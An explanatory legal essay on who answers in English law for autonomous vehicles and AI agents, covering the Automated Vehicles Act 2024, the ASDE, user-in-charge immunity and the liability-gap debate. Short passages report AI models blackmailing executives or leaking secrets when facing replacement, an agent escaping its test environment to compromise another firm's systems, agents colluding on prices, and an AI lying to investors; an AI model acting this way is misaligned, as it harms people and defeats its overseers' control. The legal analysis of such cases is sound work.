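# Legal entities answerable for AI agents when no human user is in charge

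## Who answers when a machine acts on its own

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out how Great Britain plans to let road vehicles drive themselves in public. Ordinary traffic law relies on a human driver whom a court can fine, ban or imprison. A self-driving vehicle may have nobody in the driver's seat, so the Act provides for companies to answer instead. An authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed no-user-in-charge operator (licensed operator) detects and responds to problems on journeys where no human in the vehicle is responsible for the driving. Each is an answerable entity, meaning a person or company that the law designates in advance to face claims, orders and penalties for what an autonomous system does. English law designates no such entity for AI software that acts on its own outside a vehicle, and lawyers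 disagree about how much that matters.

In one invented case, a driverless taxi with nobody aboard runs a red light on its way to collect a passenger. In another, an auction house leaves an AI agent to run its online sales overnight, and the agent accepts £400 for a customer's clock worth £9,000. No human steered the taxi or approved the sale. A police officer who stops the taxi finds no one to ticket. The clock's owner, by contrast, has several parties to blame: the auction house, the firm that sold it the software, and the company that trained the underlying AI model. The owner might also blame the agent itself, though with little basis in law.

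### Why the software cannot answer

Courts can hold only legal persons liable. A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as able to own property, make contracts, owe duties, and sue or be sued in its own name. Humans and companies are legal persons, and some legal systems recognise others. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, notes that some temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of legal personality. Legal systems choose what to grant this status to, and English law has not granted it to software. A claimant therefore cannot sue an AI system, and a prosecutor cannot charge one, however capable it is.

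The law holds those who can answer to account in three main ways. Civil liability is a duty to compensate the victim, who brings the claim and must prove it on the balance of probabilities. Between strangers the usual claim is negligence, which requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. In a few areas the law imposes strict liability, which applies whether or not the defendant was careless. Criminal liability is punishment by the state. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including, for most offences, a state of mind such as knowledge or intent. Regulatory sanctions come from a public authority that has given a company permission to do something. The authority can fine the company, attach conditions to the permission or withdraw it.

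The regulatory route matters for the empty taxi because no victim can sue if the car hit nobody, and with no driver, there is no obvious person to prosecute for the driving. Under section 8 of the 2024 Act, a single traffic infraction (driving by an authorised vehicle that breaks traffic law) is enough for the Secretary of State for Transport to vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, with or without the ASDE's agreement. No regulator authorised the agent that sold the clock, so it has no authorisation to suspend.

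### Agents, and the companies behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. In the Law Commission's example, an agent told to arrange a holiday picks a destination, searches for rooms within the budget and buys the tickets through a web browser. The hotel may have an agent too, and the two may negotiate the price with no human watching. The Commission also described a case in which the agents of two competing firms collude on prices without either firm knowing.

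Three parties are usually involved in building and using an agent. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a service, and the user sets the agent's task. The auction house is a user in this sense. One company can have more than one of these roles, and separate firms often collect data, adapt the model to a particular trade or monitor it in service.

Some of the harm that agents do will come from malfunction, as when a car's camera misreads a traffic light. Some will come from poor alignment. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably does what its developers and users intend, within the law and without harming others, and even a very competent agent can be poorly aligned. The Law Commission pointed to a June 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models email access and sensitive information inside a fictional business. When the models received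 information that the business would replace them, or that its aims now conflicted with their assigned goals, some blackmailed its executives or leaked secrets to its competitors, even when expressly instructed not to.

That setting was artificial, but a later incident affected real systems. *AI liability enters the real world*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that during a cyber security test an agent escaped its controlled environment, reached the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, while pursuing its objective. On that account, OpenAI was running its own agent in its own test, so it is fairly easy to identify who should answer for it. The case of an agent triggered by a clock is harder, because one company shaped the agent's behaviour and another left it running overnight.

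### The liability gap

The Law Commission used "liability gaps" to mean situations where an AI system causes harm, or does something else of legal significance, and no natural or legal person is liable for it. In its view, greater autonomy makes such gaps possible, and they are most likely with systems that act with little oversight and change their behaviour as they learn. It did not claim that these gaps are common.

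The Commission's main civil example is a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers had tested the robot against every applicable standard, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of trials. Nobody can establish why it injured the child. It may have classified the child as rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child were incapacitated. The makers' better defence is that they took all reasonable precautions. If they did, they breached no duty, and a negligence claim fails even though the harm was foreseeable. They could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury, but the Commission thought that argument difficult. Negligence does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism, and a machine moving about the same rooms as an infant might plainly hurt the infant somehow.

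Criminal law has a different weak point, the mental element. In the Commission's example, a company hands all its communication with investors to an AI system. The system learns that false statements bring in more agreements and starts to make them, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, a prosecutor would need to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless, meaning that it unreasonably took a risk it was aware of. Knowledge is hard to prove if nobody read the messages, and so is recklessness if the risk seemed remote when the company switched the system on. This gives companies an incentive to read less of what their agents write, although a court might well treat the absence of any checking as unreasonable in itself.

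Supply chains also make it harder to decide who is liable. Suppose a hospital uses an AI diagnostic system as its supplier intended, and a patient is harmed. The hospital owes the patient a duty of care but may have acted reasonably. The firm that prepared the data for adapting the model may have had far more influence over the error, but it has never dealt with the patient, and it is unclear whether it owes the patient any duty. The patient also has to show what went wrong inside a system that its designers may be unable to explain, which means paying for experts and asking for technical details that companies guard as trade secrets.

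The Commission took the view that a gap calls for reform only where it defeats the law's purposes in imposing liability, since plenty of harm that humans and companies do already goes uncompensated and unpunished. The paper proposed no reforms.

### The Taskforce's more confident view

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, considered much the same questions and was less worried. It published its final legal statement on 7 July 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, but Tom Whittaker observes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker was a member of the expert group that the drafters consulted.

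Like the Law Commission, the Taskforce started from the premise that AI is not a legal person, so it looked more closely at the people around the system. Within a supply chain, contracts will mostly determine who bears a loss. Where there is no relevant contract, ordinary negligence law applies. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, explained the reasoning to the Law Gazette: "In the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI".

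The Taskforce distinguished misuse by an outsider from acts of the AI itself. A knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation, and the same usually applies to an AI developer whose model a criminal misuses. When an AI acts autonomously, there is no criminal whose decision could break the chain. The Taskforce thought it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would then be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, interprets this to mean that a developer's exposure to liability grows with what the system can do unaided. Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for uses that nobody could foresee or that others had not properly tested.

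Much then depends on what counts as "unforeseeable". Each published experiment and disclosed escape makes it harder for a developer to argue that an agent's misconduct was unforeseeable, which should help claimants over time. No English court has yet said so, and the Taskforce acknowledged that nobody appears to have applied negligence law to an AI failure so far.

Under the Taskforce's approach, the clock's owner can claim against the auction house under their contract, and the auction house can claim against the firm that supplied the agent. The owner's claim is less secure if the auction house promised only to take reasonable care and did so. Lavy accepted that a deployment can cause harm without being negligent, and that strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not extend to pure software. Freshfields reports the Taskforce's position that, where nobody is at fault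 and the Act does not apply, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The injured infant may therefore be better placed than the clock's owner, because a robot is a physical product and its makers may face strict liability for a defect.

Lavy was more dismissive of the worry about proving causation, calling it more theoretical than real. He cited cases on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in which English courts relaxed the ordinary rules for workers who could not show which employer's dust had made them ill. The precedent is fair, though it took years of litigation to establish.

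The two bodies differ partly in scope. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm under private law. It therefore leaves in place the Law Commission's suggestion that a company whose AI system lies to investors would be hard to prosecute. The two bodies' accounts of negligence are compatible on the household robot, but they disagree about whether to call the result a gap.

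Parliamentary committees have since tended to share the concerns. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that gaps in the law leave some people without redress. It also complained that powerful developers can too easily pass liability on to deployers who are less able to prevent harm. That complaint applies directly to the Taskforce's reliance on contracts, because the stronger party tends to write them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed liability and redress among the gaps in Britain's rules for AI.

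### The British vehicle scheme, 2018 to December 2026

For vehicles, Parliament legislated rather than leaving the question to case law, and it dealt with compensation first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the motor insurer compensates the victim when a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and may then recover the sum from whoever was responsible. The Act did little about traffic violations that cause no accident, such as a self-driving taxi running a red light.

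The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart spent four years on the wider problem and published a joint report in January 2022. They had difficulty deciding how safe a self-driving vehicle ought to be. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists the three standards they put to the public: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they did not agree on anything more specific. The Commissions recommended that ministers set and publish the standard. The 2024 Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, requires ministers to frame their safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

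Regulations still have to supply most of the working detail. On 4 December 2025 the Department for Transport opened a call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* (2025), on matters including authorisation, operator licensing, monetary penalties and incident investigation. It closed on 5 March 2026, and the government had published no response by late July. TransportXtra reported in *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* that a further consultation on the drafted framework was promised for the second half of 2026. The department does not appear to have opened it by early December.

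So only parts of the Act are in force. The law firm Simmons & Simmons describes the first significant ones in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Most of Part 5, which allows permits for driverless services resembling taxis or buses, took effect on 15 May 2026, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. Rules reserving words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for vehicles that qualify will follow on 7 January 2027.

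The core of the scheme will take longer, because ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. Consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. A company can be an ASDE only for an authorised vehicle, so on that timetable none will hold the role before then.

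No driverless taxi had yet carried paying passengers in Britain when the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) came out in October. The committee noted that several American and Chinese cities already had fully driverless services but no European city did, and that companies testing in London hoped to start later in the year. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Christian Wolmar (2026) wrote that a couple of dozen self-driving cars were being tested in the capital. He had overtaken one that was stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. Each still had a safety driver, so a police officer who stopped one could have spoken to a person in the car.

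## User in charge and no user in charge

A safety driver in one of London's test cars can be the driver in law without touching the controls. The Law Commission (2023), advising the government on remote driving, counted anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates as a driver, along with anyone who watches the vehicle or the road so as to step in at once when safety requires it. Courts can find that someone was driving even if they had little control over the car. One court convicted a drunk man who released the parking brake of a car with locked steering and let it roll 30 feet. In a 2018 case, a man pleaded guilty to dangerous driving and lost his licence for 18 months after he set his car's driver-assistance system to 40 miles an hour on the M1 motorway and moved to the passenger seat.

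The 2024 Act changes this position only for vehicles that the Secretary of State has authorised. Until the first authorisation, everyone behind the wheel in Britain remains an ordinary driver.

### Why monitoring decides the question

To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the self-driving test, which requires that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. Under section 1(5), a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, not an individual, controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". Equipment includes software, as well as electronics outside the vehicle that interact with it.

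The monitoring condition rules out even very good driver assistance. A car that could steer itself faultlessly down a motorway for months would still fail if it relied on the person in the front seat to notice a stalled lorry. In their joint report of 2022, the Law Commissions pointed to research showing that people find it harder to supervise a task passively than to do it, and that they respond badly to an imminent collision once their minds have wandered. The Commissions accepted that there is no clear engineering boundary between assistance and self-driving, but they still wanted a sharp legal line because it is unfair to blame people for missing a hazard after telling them they could look away.

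A vehicle can pass the test and still need a human for part of the trip. The Commissions distinguished monitoring from receptivity, which is readiness to respond to a clear signal. For example, a person can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. A vehicle may therefore rely on its user to answer a clear and timely request to take over, but not to notice anything else. This is stricter than the widely used classification from the engineering standards body SAE International, under which the user of a "Level 3" system may have to notice an evident vehicle failure such as a burst tyre.

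Read literally, section 1(5) means that a car stops travelling autonomously whenever its owner chooses to watch the road with a hand near the wheel. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) suggest a more sensible reading, in which a vehicle fails the test if safety or legality *requires* someone to monitor it. The owner's legal protection is the same under either reading, because it comes from a different section that does not mention monitoring.

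### The user-in-charge

Each authorisation must label every self-driving feature as either "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge". The Department for Transport gives a motorway chauffeur system as an example of the first and an airport shuttle bus of the second. One car could have a feature of each kind, perhaps one for motorways and one for parking itself. The authorisation must therefore also specify how each feature switches on and off, so that any later dispute about which one was running can be settled.

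Under section 46, a person is the user-in-charge if the vehicle has an authorised user-in-charge feature, the feature is on, and the person is in the vehicle and in position to control it but is not doing so. Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. This immunity covers speeding, running a red light, dangerous driving and causing death by dangerous driving. It applies to criminal offences and traffic penalties, and the 2018 Act deals separately with compensation for victims.

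The protection continues briefly after the handover. If a car enters a 40-mile-an-hour zone at 60 and hands back control, the new driver will be speeding for a few seconds whatever they do. They commit no offence if the speeding results from what the car did and they drive as a careful and competent driver would in the circumstances.

For everything else, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport said this person must be awake, in the driving seat, licensed, and within the alcohol and drug limits. They are also responsible for insurance, roadworthiness, loads and children's seat belts. They need not watch the road, and may use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when they need to take over, but they may not use a hand-held phone. The UK Parliament also made it an offence to switch on a user-in-charge feature when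 it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle's condition made this dangerous. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if somebody dies as a result.

Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

- The vehicle properly asked the user to take over and the time for doing so has run out.
- The offence concerns where the vehicle is parked or standing, and the user chose to get out and leave it there.
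- The vehicle used a road or entered an area without payment of a toll or charge, such as the M6 Toll or London's congestion charge.
- The feature was on outside its authorised places or circumstances because the user deliberately interfered with the equipment, or knew that someone else had.

The tampering exception is narrow. The user keeps the immunity if a software fault lets the feature run on a road where it is not authorised, or if the user could not reasonably have known that the government had suspended the authorisation. Parking and tolls are more minor matters, which Parliament left to the person best placed to deal with them. The expired deadline is the exception most likely to matter in a serious case.

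### How a transition demand works

A transition demand is a timed request from the vehicle that the user-in-charge take over the driving. Take a car that can drive itself only on motorways and is approaching its exit while the user watches a film on the built-in screen. Section 7 requires ministers to write authorisation rules that secure five objectives, as far as is reasonably practicable, and they follow roughly the order of events:

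1. The car issues the demand in a form that anyone who might legally be its user-in-charge can perceive, including disabled users. Hearing loss affects about one in six people in the UK and does not stop them driving cars, so a chime alone would not do. The Law Commissions recommended vibration as well as sound and light.
2. The transition period begins. It must be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it.
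3. Throughout that period the car must go on driving itself safely and legally. The user is still immune.
4. When the period ends, the car must alert the user again. From this moment the immunity no longer applies.
5. If the user has still not taken over, the car must deal with the situation safely.

The Act does not specify the length of the period. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, sets a minimum of ten seconds, after which the car must begin a "minimal risk manoeuvre", bringing itself safely to a stop. A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 310 metres in ten seconds. The Department for Transport called the ten-second minimum a de facto international benchmark but asked whether Britain should set a minimum at all, and whether it should vary with the situation or the user. It noted that the draft UN regulation on automated driving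 systems more generally would leave manufacturers to justify their own figure.

A user who sleeps through the whole sequence loses the immunity but is not answerable for everything that follows. If the car breaks the rules on handling an unresponsive user, for example by continuing at full speed past the exit and into roadworks, section 48(2) restores the immunity for offences that result. A court also may not attribute the car's behaviour to a user who did not in fact cause it. A prosecutor would therefore probably concentrate on the failure to take over. The Act makes no special allowance for a user who has a heart attack at the wheel, so that user would have to rely on the general criminal defences.

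### Journeys with no user in charge

A no-user-in-charge feature makes no transition demands to anyone inside, since it must be able to complete the journey without a person ready to take control. Section 12(2) defines a no-user-in-charge journey as one by a vehicle with such a feature during which, at any point, the feature is on or nobody in the vehicle is controlling the vehicle. Because of the words "at any point", the whole trip counts even if a lorry drives itself for most of its route and a human climbs in to drive the last mile. A trip also counts if someone in a control room steers the empty lorry for a stretch with the feature off. A licensed operator must oversee any no-user-in-charge journey.

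Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight. A person commits the offence by using a vehicle on a road or in a public place, or causing or permitting someone else to, while no individual is in control or in position to take control. The person commits no offence if both an authorised no-user-in-charge feature is on for as long as nobody is in that position and a licensed operator oversees the journey. A person also has a defence if they prove that they did not know the facts and could not reasonably have known them. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five years if the vehicle seriously injures someone and life if it kills someone.

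The Department for Transport says the intended result is that a human or a company is always responsible for the vehicle's operation.

### Four people near the line

The legal position of a person who falls asleep in the driving seat of a car with a user-in-charge feature is uncertain. The Department for Transport has said that users must stay awake, and the Law Commissions expected them to monitor their own drowsiness even in a car that also monitors it. But the test in section 46 is only whether the person is "in position to exercise control". If a sleeper in the driving seat meets that test, they remain immune when the car runs a red light, at least until a transition period expires. Otherwise they have no immunity and may also be committing the section 53 offence, because nobody is in position to take over. A court or new regulations will have to settle the question, which does not arise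 in a driverless taxi, where the occupant may sleep.

The passenger in the back of that taxi would have no driving responsibilities in the front seat either, because a no-user-in-charge feature does not make anyone the user-in-charge. But someone who switches on a motorway feature and then climbs into the back stops being the user-in-charge and loses the immunity for what the car does next. Section 49 still treats them as the driver until another person takes their place or the feature goes off. They also commit the section 53 offence, and the man on the M1 would also have broken the law in an authorised car.

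Under the Law Commission's approach, a remote assistant who suggests a path is not a driver, as long as they only advise and are not watching in order to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. In a typical case, a taxi stops because its software has classified something in the lane as too big to drive over. An assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and advises proceeding. The software uses this advice but still independently checks whether the path is safe.

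The distinction between advising a vehicle and driving it is less clear than it sounds. TRL, a transport research organisation, told the Commission that if a vehicle's minimal risk manoeuvre is simply an emergency stop, then "advising" one looks very much like braking. Oxbotica, a self-driving software company, observed that even someone sitting in a modern car often only sends requests to electronic systems. The Commission conceded that the distinction is "a matter of fact and degree" for the court in each case. To make the distinction matter less, it recommended that the same licensed operator answer to the regulator for both kinds of remote work.

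Someone who steers a vehicle remotely is plainly a driver, and would still be one if they only worked the brakes. While they steer, the vehicle is not travelling autonomously, because an individual is controlling it. They count as a person in control for the purposes of section 53, which does not require that person to be in the vehicle. But section 46 does require a user-in-charge to be in the vehicle, so a remote driver cannot be one and has no immunity under section 47.

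### The moral crumple zone

Any scheme that keeps a human in the driving seat of a self-driving car raises the suspicion that the human is there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame despite having had little control over the system, and that this protects the technology.

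One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Investigators found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own safety features, which might have stopped the car, were off. The safety driver was looking down. Within days of the crash, the local police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the driver.

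In an authorised British car, the person in that seat would be a user-in-charge. If the car hit someone while they were looking down at the built-in screen, they would commit no driving offence unless an exception applied. The immunity therefore answers Elish's concern well for the time when the car is meant to be driving itself. It doesn't cover the safety driver of a test car, who has to monitor it and is an ordinary driver, so the Tempe driver would have been just as exposed to prosecution in London.

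Another of Elish's cases, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, involved a handover from autopilot to pilots. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots used to monitoring had to diagnose a stall amid a confusion of alarms. All 228 people aboard died less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. Elish pointed out that, under American certification standards, an autopilot is functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the human is recognised as having malfunctioned.

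Section 48 works in a similar way, because the immunity ends when a proper transition period does, but there are important differences. An authorised car must drive safely while it waits for the user to take over, and it must cope if nobody responds. A driver who takes over in time is not to blame for trouble that the car caused and that careful driving could not have avoided. If the car breaks traffic law while its feature is still on, the regulator can act against the ASDE whether or not anyone prosecutes the user.

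Much still depends on how long users will have to take back control, which nobody has set. Ten seconds is enough time to grab a steering wheel, but may not be enough to understand a complicated junction after watching a film for half an hour. If ministers approve periods that are too short, users will become liable before they understand what is happening around them.

Another weakness is that section 51, as the UK Parliament enacted it, requires defendants to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that no transition period had expired. The best evidence will be the car's log. UN Regulation 157 already requires lane-keeping systems to record the date and time of each activation, deactivation and transition demand, so the log should exist. The defendant will still need access to it, and will be relying on a system that the manufacturer designed.

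Elish was writing about public blame in the United States rather than legal liability, and legal immunity cannot stop the press from blaming the person in the front seat. In law, the remote driver is now more likely than that person to be the crumple zone. The Law Commission wanted to move away from blaming individuals when an organisation is mainly at fault, and proposed a defence for remote drivers where a competent and careful driver in their circumstances would not have known of the problem or avoided the offence. But the immunity Parliament enacted covers only people who are, or have just been, in the car.

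## The authorised self-driving entity

The driverless taxi that ran a red light shows how a vehicle gets an ASDE, the company responsible for its driving. Suppose a carmaker built the taxi, a software firm wrote its driving system, and the two companies want it to carry passengers around central Birmingham with nobody at the wheel.

### From type approval to the public register

The taxi first needs type approval, the long-established check that a model of vehicle meets technical standards for safety, security and environmental performance. Without it the owner cannot register the taxi for the road. Unlike type approval, authorisation affects who is responsible for the driving. The Department for Transport plans for the Vehicle Certification Agency to carry out both.

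The agency will apply the self-driving test to a named feature of the vehicle. For the taxi, the authorisation would name a city-driving feature, give its mode as no-user-in-charge and describe how it switches on and off. It would also specify where and in what circumstances the taxi passes the test, perhaps on every road inside the ring road except in snow. The Department for Transport gives the example of a vehicle that might pass only on motorways in daylight. The permitted places may include car parks if the feature is also meant for roads.

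One authorisation can cover a single vehicle, several identified vehicles or every vehicle of a type. The taxi's makers would presumably want one for the whole type, to avoid applying for each car separately. Ministers can attach conditions to a particular authorisation in addition to the requirements that apply to all authorisations.

Section 6 requires ministers to ensure that every authorisation has an ASDE at all times. The authorisation takes effect only when the government enters it in a public register, which must name the ASDE. If the taxi damages someone's wing mirror, that person can look up which company answers for its driving without finding out who wrote the software.

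### The statement of safety principles

Under section 2(10), the minister cannot authorise a vehicle until the statement of safety principles is in place, because the self-driving test would have little content without it. The test requires that a vehicle can travel "safely", which section 1(7) defines, almost circularly, as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard". The statement sets out for companies what the minister will look for. Both Houses must approve the first version, but later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

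The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in June 2026, and no final version appears to have reached Parliament by early December. Under the draft's ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and follow the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times, including in unexpected events;
3. predict and detect hazards, and respond to them early;
4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather;
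5. behave in ways that other road users can predict;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any one group;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services and respond to their instructions;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it operates, so that any comparison with human drivers uses sober, attentive, law-abiding British ones.

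The minister must have "particular regard" to these principles but need not treat them as a checklist, so a vehicle might fall short on one and still pass. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT) asked for more detail on how the minister would use them to decide. The draft leaves out cyber security, software updates and the handover to a user-in-charge, which the department intends to cover in other rules.

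### How safe is safe enough?

Ministers must frame the principles so that British roads are safer with authorised vehicles than without them. The draft would require these vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is the lowest standard the Act allows for that comparison.

The department argued that this is still a higher standard than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Vehicles that drive as well as careful people should therefore reduce crashes overall. That follows if they mostly replace journeys by ordinary drivers, but it is less clear if they mostly replace bus trips. The department also cited research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. This is good evidence that Waymo's vehicles did better than average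 drivers. It is weaker evidence about how they compare with careful and competent drivers, because ordinary crash statistics do not separate those drivers from everyone else.

British courts already use a similar phrase in dangerous-driving cases, when they ask how far someone's driving fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The standard works reasonably well for a single incident. It is harder to apply to a fleet, because careful drivers also crash sometimes and nobody has established how often a fleet may do so.

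The department responds by assessing a vehicle's behaviour at the authorisation stage. It expects good safety outcomes if the vehicle anticipates hazards and gives cyclists room as a careful driver would. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems and has a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

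The department decided against a numerical target, such as requiring a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, local collision records are sometimes unreliable, and crash figures become available only after a vehicle is authorised. These are fair reasons not to require a number at the outset, but they will be less persuasive once large fleets are on the road, when the minister will have to report every year on how well the vehicles perform.

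Critics have found the standard too low, too vague or both. CIHT wanted vehicles to show a significant reduction in deaths and serious injuries, not just match careful drivers. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), commenting before there was a draft, asked for clear and objective ways to measure safety. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology association, supported the draft but also asked for clear definitions and objective metrics. The request for objective measures deserves some weight because it comes from both the industry and the lawyers who sue it.

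A vehicle must also travel "legally", which means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A vehicle commits an infraction if, while an authorised feature is on, it does something that would be an offence if a human in control did it, or that would lead to a penalty charge. Section 44(3) requires the regulator to assume that nobody can prove anything about that human's state of mind. Running a red light is therefore an infraction whatever the cause, but an offence that depends on intent is not.

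The Act does not specify how low a risk is acceptable, or whether some infractions matter more than others. The minister will have to decide, for example, whether to accept a taxi that strays briefly into a bus lane every week, or one that runs a red light once a year. Passing the test does not excuse later infractions.

### What the ASDE takes on

The UK Parliament left ministers to define the ASDE's main duty in regulations, which do not yet exist. Under the Act, they must impose requirements designed to give the ASDE "general responsibility" for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test, so far as they consider this reasonably practicable.

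The word "continues" means that the taxi must remain able to pass its driving test for as long as it is authorised, whereas most human drivers pass theirs once. The ASDE may have to update the software if traffic law changes, and may also want to add new streets or correct a fault that it has found in service. The department has asked when such changes should require a fresh authorisation. A threshold that is too low will delay safety fixes, while one that is too high may let the software on the road gradually become quite different from the software that the agency assessed.

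A company must also meet three standards, including good repute and competence, to become and remain an ASDE. Good repute is already required of licensed bus and lorry operators, and a company with unspent convictions for serious or relevant offences would not have it. The department may also consider references and disciplinary action by other regulators. To show competence, an ASDE might submit a documented safety management system that sets out each role's responsibilities and required skills.

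Good financial standing means having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator, and pay any penalties or redress. The department suggested that a company might show this with a bank balance, an overdraft facility or insurance, and that the requirement could vary with fleet size. The costs it listed do not include compensation for crash victims, presumably because a motor insurer pays them first. But that insurer may later try to recover the money from the ASDE, and the regulations ought to allow for this.

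### Varying, suspending and withdrawing an authorisation

The department expects most changes to an authorisation to happen by agreement, for example to extend the taxi's permitted area. Under section 8(4), the Secretary of State can act without the ASDE's agreement if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, if an authorisation requirement is not met, or if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test in all its permitted places and circumstances. If a new tram line caused the taxi to make errors on three streets, varying the authorisation to remove those streets might be enough.

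Under section 8(3), the Secretary of State may suspend or temporarily vary an authorisation if they suspect that one of these grounds exists and propose to enquire into it. This makes sense for vehicles that share software. If an error sent one taxi through a red light, every taxi running the same version might do the same the next day, and finding the cause could take weeks. The suspension must end when the enquiry does, except for any time the Secretary of State needs to act on the findings, but the Act sets no time limit on the enquiry.

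The minister must normally give the ASDE notice of the reasons and a chance to respond before suspending its authorisation. In an urgent case, the minister can suspend it at once and consider objections afterwards. The ASDE can appeal to a tribunal. If the suspension was for an established infraction, the ASDE can argue that the infraction never happened. A suspension based only on suspicion is harder to challenge, because the ASDE has to show that the decision was unreasonable or the procedure faulty.

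The effect of a suspension on the public depends on the type of feature. If a motorway feature is suspended, the car's owner can still drive by hand. But the taxi cannot keep running without a driver, because anyone who knowingly used it that way would commit the section 53 offence. One authorisation can cover a whole type of vehicle, so a single notice could stop the whole fleet. The ASDE therefore has a strong reason to prevent even minor infractions from recurring, although a minister may hesitate to use such a drastic power once thousands of people rely on the service.

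### What the ASDE is not

The ASDE is not the taxi's driver. When the taxi runs a red light, the regulator considers what offence a human in control would have committed, but only to establish that there was an infraction. The ASDE then faces regulatory sanctions, which include fines, orders to put things right and action against its authorisation. Neither the ASDE nor anyone else is prosecuted for running the light, as the taxi has no user-in-charge either.

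An ASDE is still subject to criminal law. It could face a charge of corporate manslaughter, and it commits an offence under the 2024 Act if it gives the regulator misleading safety information. It does not have to be the vehicle's manufacturer, owner or insurer, and it may also be the licensed operator. Being an ASDE does not by itself make a company liable to compensate someone the taxi injures.

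### An injured pedestrian's claim

Suppose the taxi hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* lets her claim from the taxi's insurer for the injury and any damaged property. She has to show that the taxi was driving itself when the accident happened and at least partly caused it, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless or explain what went wrong in the software.

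Under the 2024 Act, authorisation will replace the 2018 Act's list of vehicles, and a vehicle will be "driving itself" when it travels with an authorised feature on. Whether the insurer has to pay could therefore depend on the taxi's records. The Law Commissions recommended that vehicles record the time and place whenever a self-driving feature switches on or off or the vehicle detects a collision. They wanted companies to keep the data for 39 months, which covers the three years allowed for an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the records. The department is considering that period and whether to make companies share the data with insurers.

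The pedestrian's own conduct can reduce what she receives. If she stepped into the road while looking at her phone, and a court held her 25% to blame, a £40,000 claim would be worth £30,000. The insurer cannot use the policy's terms to avoid paying her. If the insured person made forbidden software changes or failed to install a safety-critical update, the policy may exclude that person's own injuries, but the insurer would still have to pay the pedestrian and could then try to recover the money from the insured person.

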